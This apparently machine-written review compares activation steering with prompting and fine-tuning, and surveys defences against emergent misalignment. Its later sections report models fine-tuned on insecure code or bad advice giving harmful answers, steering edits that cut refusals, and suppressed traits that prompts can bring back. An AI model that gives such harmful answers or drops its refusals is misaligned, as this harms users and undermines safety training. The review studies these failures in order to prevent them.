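| Method, 9B model | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Retention, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 95 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 83 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 96 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 76 |
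| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 88 |

On this model, A-PSR had a much stronger effect than LoRA with about the same losses, and it did better than full fine-tuning in every column on both models. Evidently, weight updates don't inherently have milder side effects either. A blunter prompt, with an instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, produced the largest gain on the 9B model (1.45) but reduced relevance by 0.51.

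### The same push on every token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*, which examines how prompting changes a model's activations. They had the model answer with a steering instruction in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. A fixed vector is applied with equal strength at every token, including those where an instruction would have changed almost nothing.

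Their replacement keeps a single direction but lets the activation set the strength:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+\alpha\,\max(0,\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b)\,\mathbf v.$$

Training sets $\mathbf v$, $\mathbf w$ and $b$ so that the edit imitates the effect of the instruction. With $b=-1$, a token where $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h=0.5$ gets no edit, and a token where $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h=4$ gets an edit of $3\alpha\mathbf v$. A-PSR edits every layer this way, and a version called S-PSR edits only one.

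Results for the single-layer version, S-PSR, show that varying the strength across tokens is not enough. On the 2B model, S-PSR gained 0.78 but lost 0.38 in fluency, which is worse than the RePS vector, which applies the same strength to every token. On the 9B model, S-PSR gained 1.22 and lost only 0.14 in fluency.

The choice of layer may explain much of this difference. Yang and colleagues edited layer 20 in both models for all the single-layer methods. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model, which leaves few layers to turn the edit into good text, but only halfway through the larger one. In the AxBench comparison, RePS vectors on the 2B model scored higher at layer 10 than at layer 20, though on different concepts. Vectors may therefore have done poorly in the first table partly because of the layer Yang and colleagues chose.

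The comparison between LoRA and LoReFT is fairer because, on each model, both edited the same four layers at rank 4 and were trained with SFT on the answers that contained the concept. LoReFT had a stronger effect, larger losses and lower retention on both models. Its larger side effects seem to reflect the strength of the edit more than a tendency to do more damage at a given strength. A weaker LoReFT edit might have matched LoRA, but we can't tell because each method was tested at only one strength. LoReFT also edits only ten prompt tokens, whereas LoRA acts on every token.

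### Training on fewer examples

If training a whole matrix makes a model memorise its examples, using fewer examples should hurt weight updates more than vectors. SteerScope tests this by retraining each method on 6, 12, 36 or 72 of the 144 labelled answers for each concept. Sample efficiency is the share of the harmonic-mean gain from all 144 answers that a method keeps when trained on fewer, at the same steering factor.

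On the 9B model, DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its gain with only a few examples. HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, did too, though its developers had already trained it on many concepts. LoRA needed more data to approach its full effect, which fits the argument about memorising. But A-PSR and ReFT-r1 also needed more data, even though ReFT-r1 learns only one direction at one layer.

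Yang and colleagues also tested how much results depend on which examples a method is trained on. They drew five sets of 24 answers for each concept and retrained the methods on each set. The table shows the average gain in the harmonic mean, next to the gain from training on the full data in the language test.

| Method | 2B, 24 answers | 2B, 144 answers | 9B, 24 answers | 9B, 144 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
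| Prompting (no training data) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| RePS vector | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The two tests used different prompts and ways of sampling text, so small differences between their scores mean little. Prompting's scores moved by about 0.05 even though it doesn't learn from these examples, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference to ignore. Among the larger drops, methods with more adjustable values didn't consistently lose more. On the 9B model, LoRA lost most of its gain, while the RePS vector kept two-thirds. On the 2B model, LoRA kept about half of its gain, the RePS vector a third and DiffMean an eighth.

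DiffMean's results on the 2B model also varied least between the five sets, with a standard deviation of 0.04 against 0.10 for LoRA. This low variation reflects how little effect DiffMean had with 24 answers, rather than stability. A direction computed from randomly shuffled labels had a similar standard deviation of 0.03.

Too little training can also explain why a method loses its effect on small data, because a method that has learned too little will do as badly on new prompts as one that has memorised its examples. LoRA trained for 24 epochs in batches of 36, using only answers that contained the concept. That gives 48 updates when there are 72 such answers, but at most 24 when there are 12. LoRA's collapse on the 9B model might therefore be due to too little training rather than overfitting.

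### What SteerScope leaves untested

In SteerScope, no method that changes weights used a preference loss. LoRA and full fine-tuning used SFT, and RePS, the only preference loss tested, trained only a vector. The results are good evidence against assuming that steering has few side effects, but they don't show how DPO compares with steering. DPO's known failures, such as likelihood displacement, come from training the model to make a rejected answer less likely, which SFT never does.

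Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts because it is resource-intensive, and the language test used 13 of them on the smaller model and 15 on the larger. The other methods were tested on 50 concepts in that test, so the scores for full fine-tuning are much less certain. Yang and colleagues also chose each steering factor on the same English prompts they used to report its effect, which slightly inflates the reported effect of the methods that had a factor to choose.

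Which method does the most damage often depends on the side-effect metric used, more so on the 2B model. On the 9B model, refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics. A developer can't tell from an average over eleven such metrics whether a particular ability is undamaged.

### Adding a concept and removing one

SteerScope only tests adding a concept. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing concepts, on three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3-3B. They tested the base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version trained to follow instructions. They tried to add 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots and golf, and to make the models less toxic.

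Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts more effectively than three steering methods, and with more fluent text. When steering worked, the text often kept repeating the concept. But all three steering methods were better than prompting and fine-tuning at reducing toxicity. The fine-tuning was a rank-2 LoRA update trained with SFT for 30 steps, so this is another comparison without a preference loss.

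*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that DPO reduced toxicity more than subtracting a single direction did. The toxicity result here may differ because SFT, unlike DPO, has no term that lowers the probability of a toxic continuation. If so, a preference loss helps most when the aim is to remove a behaviour, but nobody has compared SFT, DPO and steering on the same toxicity data.

Steering barely worked for adding concepts to the instruction-tuned models, whose answers mostly looked the same as without it. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, but A-PSR and RePS had large effects on both SteerScope models, which are also instruction-tuned. The methods probably explain the difference. Macocco and colleagues tested a difference of means, a direction from a classifier and a map between two distributions of activations, none of which learns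 from the probability of the steered text. DiffMean doesn't learn from it either, and was also weak in SteerScope. It seems safer to say that instruction-tuned models resist directions computed from activations alone.

Macocco and colleagues also tested a common check for damage, which is to measure the perplexity of the steered text under a second model and treat low values as a sign of fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had no correlation with fluency as rated by a judge model. A line that only repeated that carrots are carrots had a perplexity of 4.3, while a well-formed question about the sound of a carrot had 50.3. The share of distinct words in a text, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Perplexity could also hide damage from preference training, because any repetition that DPO's squeezing effect causes would lower it.

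The judge agreed fairly well with human raters on fluency and on the presence of the concept, but less well on relevance. Unlike the raters, it gave full marks to answers that merely expanded on an instruction's wording. SteerScope used a different judge, but most of its trained methods lost the most points on relevance, so those losses are somewhat uncertain.

### Side effects in fluent text

Steering can change a model's behaviour in ways that are not obviously damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 that includes thoroughness, taking the initiative and spotting harmful intent. They tested three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and limited each steering vector to strengths at which the text did not degenerate. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each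 of the 67 behaviours.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. An edit can therefore affect behaviours other than its target even when the text stays fluent.

About 64 per cent of the variation in side effects lay along a single axis from brief answers to elaborate ones. Models also often learn to favour length and formatting from preference training, although response length explained at most 19 per cent of the effects here.

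The similarity between two steering vectors' directions predicted side effects poorly, and the best such measure explained only 23 per cent of the variation. This is partly because a similarity measure gives one value for each pair of vectors, while the side effect can depend on which of the two is applied. On the 4-billion-parameter model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs, and any symmetric measure must get one of the two wrong.

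Ong and colleagues instead used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects later layers, then used a simple classifier for each behaviour to estimate the effect on that behaviour. For the side effects they flagged as major, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests. Ong and colleagues did not apply the method to fine-tuned models, so there is no comparable account of DPO's side effects.

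### Ratings of adaptation methods

Ostermann and colleagues used earlier papers to rate each method on eight criteria. The table simplifies their ratings to good, mixed and poor. Specificity means changing the target behaviour without affecting others. Fine-tuning includes RLHF, and trained steering refers to methods such as LoReFT.

| Criterion | Fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompting | Difference-based steering | Trained steering |
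|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Generalisation | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Specificity | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Efficient use of computing power | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Efficient use of data | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Combining several changes | Poor | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Ease of use | Poor | Poor | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
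| Reversibility | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Good |

The specificity ratings are hard to reconcile with SteerScope, where prompting had the fewest side effects relative to its strength and DiffMean did badly. For difference-based steering, the rating is based partly on a report that steering lowered MMLU scores by only 2 to 4 per cent. But MMLU can't detect repetitive or irrelevant answers, which were common failures of steering in the newer experiments. Ostermann and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and they ran no experiments.

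Some of the other ratings are better supported. LoRA kept most of its gain in other languages on both models, and DiffMean retained 46 to 88 per cent, roughly in line with the generalisation ratings. On data, Ostermann and colleagues cite an estimate that difference-based vectors need 80 to 100 pairs of examples before their effects become stable. DiffMean had 12 pairs' worth of answers in SteerScope's small-sample test, which may be why it had almost no effect on the 2B model.

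## Using steering to limit what fine-tuning changes

Developers can also steer a model during fine-tuning to limit what the training changes. Most experiments on this use SFT rather than a preference loss. They address the problem that training on narrow data can alter behaviour in areas the data don't cover, which is different from the problem of a growing margin.

### Learning too broadly

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. One suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical, legal and security advice, and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

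In emergent misalignment, a model generalises too broadly from its fine-tuning data rather than memorising it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful medical answers. On held-out medical questions, 52 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, so it had learned a pattern that carried over to new prompts. But 20 per cent of its answers to general questions were also misaligned, up from 0.1 per cent before training. Testing the model only on held-out medical questions would not have revealed this wider misalignment.

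Kaczér and colleagues discuss two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning may make the model forget its earlier safety training. The second, which Soligo and others argue for, is that becoming harmful in general may take a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful only in medicine. If that smaller change shifts the activations mostly along one direction, steering could offset it.

### Adding a trait during training

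In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and others proposed preventative steering, which adds a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. To get a vector for "evil", they have the model answer questions under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one. A judge model discards answers that don't match their prompt. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets of remaining answers, as in DiffMean. The developer adds a multiple of it to every token's activation while training the weights as usual, and removes it afterwards.

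A made-up example with a single number shows why this might work. Suppose an activation starts at 0 along the trait direction, and the loss is its squared distance from 3, the value that best fits the training data.

| Vector added | Starting loss | Shift learned by the weights | Position once the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
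| 7 | 16 | −4 | −4 |

A vector of the right size leaves the weights nothing to learn along this direction. If the vector is larger, the weights learn to counteract it, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. A real model can also learn the trait through other directions and layers.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction during training instead of adding one. With a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf v}$ for the unwanted concept, the edit is

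$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h-(\mathbf h\cdot\hat{\mathbf v})\,\hat{\mathbf v}.$$

Later layers then receive the same input wherever the activation lies along $\hat{\mathbf v}$. The loss cannot depend on that position, so its gradient along $\hat{\mathbf v}$ is zero and training does not push the activation in that direction. In the example, the weights would stay at 0. Full ablation has no strength setting to tune, but the developer must identify the right concept in advance, and training can still produce the same behaviour in another way.

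### Steering during training or afterwards

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared preventative steering with subtracting the same vector after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Such training can make a model more likely to invent facts, so they raised the strength of each method until the model's hallucination score returned to about 20 out of 100, its level before training.

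| Model | Strength | Accuracy on new facts, per cent | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6 | – |
| Trained, no steering | – | 93 | – |
| Trained, then steered while answering | 2.0 | 37 | Fell substantially |
| Steered during training only | 1.25 | 79 | Preserved |

The comparison is fair because both methods edited all layers and reached the same hallucination score. Steering during training had much smaller side effects. Chen and Arditi describe them as minor, but the accuracy that the training was meant to provide fell by 14 points, which is not trivial.

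They also used preventative steering when fine-tuning on harmless medical data. MMLU hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. This is the kind of overshoot expected from the last rows of the invented example. It is welcome for hallucination, but could be a problem for a trait the model needs in moderation.

An audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), found weaker results. They trained three models on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised each trait to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength, 3. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, that the model answered.

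| Model | Trait | Trait with steering, per cent | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

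The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Training on the hallucination data had apparently reduced refusals, and the vector may have prevented much of that reduction. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one test's score for harmful answers fell from 67 to 61 per cent, while compliance with unsafe requests in another rose from 42 to 59. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so they did not reflect these changes.

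Tang and colleagues steered one layer at strengths up to 3, which may be why so much of the trait remained. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also steered one layer and got better results at a strength of 5 than at 1. Steering while answering pushed the traits below 6 per cent in the audit. But Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which had never trained on the bad data, so those figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

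### Comparing steering with a KL penalty

A developer can also limit what the model learns by changing the objective instead of steering activations. Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training data. They also tried inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to misbehave in the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. Finally, they tried mixing in 5 per cent safe examples, leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did.

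The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over training sets of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good method lowers this percentage on general questions but keeps it high on held-out questions from the same domain as the training data, where it measures whether the model can still learn from that data.

| Method | 7B, general | 7B, same domain | 32B, general | 32B, same domain |
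|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Preventative steering reduced general misalignment the most on both models, but it also blocked much of the narrow behaviour. On the 32B model, misaligned answers to medical questions fell from 64 to 3 per cent. The "evil" vector seems to have suppressed harmful answers of most kinds, including medical ones. On the 7B model, steering beats the KL penalty in the same-domain column only because of insecure code. On the other three datasets, the penalty preserved more of the narrow behaviour.

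The KL penalty did worse on an arithmetic task with redefined operators, such as a plus sign that means multiplication. When the plus and multiplication signs were swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 per cent accuracy, preventative steering reached 35 per cent, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty stayed at 0 per cent. A penalty measured on the training data discourages the changes needed to learn from those data, and here the original model gave the right answers very low probability.

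Preventative steering even helped on questions in Faroese, where accuracy over five runs rose from 40.7 to 48.9 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector might have reduced overfitting, but say that the reason is unclear. The "evil" vector has no obvious connection with Faroese, so repeating the runs with a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

Reinforcement learning produced the opposite result. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. When the "evil" vector was added during training, accuracy ended at 66 per cent with a strength of 1 and 38 per cent with a strength of 5. Accuracy still reached 91 per cent with inoculation prompting and 88 per cent with a KL penalty. This is probably because SFT supplies the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model writes them itself.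 If the vector spoils those answers, the model earns little reward and has little to learn from. The same risk would apply to preference training on pairs generated by a steered model, but not to DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

### Measuring the penalty on other data

The KL penalty need not apply to the training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, measured it on a small separate set of examples of good behaviour:

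$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{alignment data}}.$$

The model can then change freely on the task but is penalised for moving away from the original model on the alignment data. Training computes this penalty as an explicit term at every step, whereas the penalty implied by DPO can lose its effect when labels are unanimous.

They tested seven methods in two settings. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 helpful, honest and harmless examples as alignment data. Adding these examples to the training mix did not make answers to general questions safer. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty gave one of the two best trade-offs, and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, run alongside the main training, gave the other. Both beat more elaborate methods, including one that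 restricts weight updates to a "safety-aligned" subspace. So a preference loss can also protect a model against the side effects of SFT.

The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker in the other setting. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors, in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at mathematics but began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities. The penalty was promising, but gradient projection did best. It removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient on the alignment data. The 95 per cent confidence intervals over six runs were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

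A KL penalty may make better use of the same examples than SFT, because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token with the original model's, while SFT only raises the probability of one written answer. The penalty also doesn't pull the model towards another author's style.

Mixing in safe data worked much better for Kaczér and colleagues, although 5 per cent of their training set is only about 270 examples. Some of the difference is probably due to the diversity of their safe data, which came from a broad instruction dataset. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they mixed in a more varied set.

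A model can overfit the alignment data itself. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added training examples with one word from another category, the model usually recovered the right colours for that word but not for other words in its category. Adding examples with five words from one category often improved accuracy in other categories too, though accuracy on words for negative emotions recovered slowly. A small alignment set may likewise prevent misalignment only in situations similar to its examples. The penalty's protection can also be temporary, since Soligo and others found that misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

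### Steering vectors and inoculation prompts

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) lists preventative steering as another way to make a model learn some things from its data and not others. The two methods seem similar because both supply the trait during training and withdraw it afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared them on openly malicious training data at matched strengths.

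To match the two methods, the researchers rewrote all the training answers in capital letters. A selective defence should stop the model from learning malice but let it learn to write in capitals. The researchers chose strengths at which both methods blocked capitalisation about equally.

| Training | "Evil" score, out of 100 | Text in capitals, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4 |
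| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8 |

Both methods reduced malice by more than half, but they also removed about half of a harmless habit of using capitals. Stronger settings removed nearly all of both. Random vectors of the same length left 98 per cent of the malice in place, so the vector's direction matters.

The methods differed more when the model was already malicious before the defended training began. Compared with undefended training on the same data, steering lowered the "evil" score by 61 points, while inoculation lowered it by 0.7. In a milder case, inoculation worked somewhat better with a single fixed prompt than with one drawn at random from three, but steering was still far more effective.

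The gradients may explain why. Without a defence, training pushes activations further along the "evil" direction. Inoculation prompts reduced that push to nearly zero, while steering reversed it, as in the invented example when the vector is larger than 3. Inoculation also made the model assign the training data a higher probability from the start, but steering could lower that probability at strengths that protected the model. The usual explanation, that the weights have less to learn because the prompt or vector already supplies the trait, therefore fits inoculation better than steering. The gradient along this direction is only part of the explanation, though. Steering reversed the gradient, but the model still ended up with a score of 37.5, so it must have learned much of the trait in other ways.

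The evidence is too weak to rank the two methods as defences for an ordinary model. Grant and colleagues asked 20 questions ten times each and calculated their error bars as if all 200 answers were independent. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the 6-point gap in the table may be noise. Kaczér and colleagues' misalignment test is narrower, with eight questions in three formats each. The 7B model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time, a rate that one of the 24 prompts could produce alone. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't fix this. Each score also came from a single training run. The gaps between the two methods on legal and security advice are more convincing, at about 16 points each on the 7B model.

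A low score on ordinary questions also doesn't mean the trait is gone. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that some prompts can bring a suppressed behaviour back, especially those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Grant and colleagues saw a related effect in both methods, where most of the malice left after training disappeared when they changed the system prompt. A test under one system prompt can therefore be misleading about how the model behaves under another.

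### Steering built into the weights

Preventative steering applies a vector only during training. A developer may instead want to make a steering edit permanent and let customers fine-tune the model further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an edit survives that fine-tuning in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. An earlier version appeared at an ICLR workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*.

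To make answers shorter, they found a direction $\mathbf d$ of length 1 for brevity and changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf W\leftarrow\mathbf W+a\,\mathbf d\mathbf d^{\top}\mathbf W.$$

This multiplies each matrix's output along $\mathbf d$ by $1+a$. With $a=0.5$, an output of 2 along the direction becomes 3, and an output of 0 stays at 0. The edit can therefore strengthen an existing tendency but, unlike an added vector, cannot create one.

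They then trained all the weights of five edited models, using either SFT on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, or RLHF on the Helpful and Harmless data. The table gives the average answer length in tokens when models were asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | RLHF without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
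| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

The effect survived RLHF in all five models. After SFT, the models kept 73 per cent of it on average, but the results varied widely. The Llama models kept all of it or gave even shorter answers, Qwen lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's loss amounted to only 10 tokens because its answers were very short to begin with.

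Glass and colleagues did not report brevity after SFT on unedited models, which makes these figures harder to interpret. Training on OpenOrca might shorten the Llama models' answers by itself, in which case the edit would explain less of their brevity after SFT. The RLHF results include this control, and they clearly show that the edit still had an effect.

Across all the runs, including others that suppressed refusals, training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length while the brevity edit stayed in its weights, so the model must have changed in other ways that cancelled the effect. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that DPO left toxic neurons in place but changed how often the model activated them. A developer therefore can't inspect the weights to confirm that steering still works.

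Suppressed refusals came back more readily than long answers. The edit had lowered the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 per cent, and SFT raised it to 61, although only about 0.1 per cent of the OpenOrca examples contain refusals. After RLHF it was 7 per cent. Glass and colleagues conclude that steering fades when later training works against it. That is plausible, but they did not vary the number of refusals in the data. SFT also ran for more than twice as many steps as RLHF at ten times the learning rate, so its larger effect may not come from the objective. They also did not test models that had learned brevity through fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether brevity learned that way would have lasted longer.
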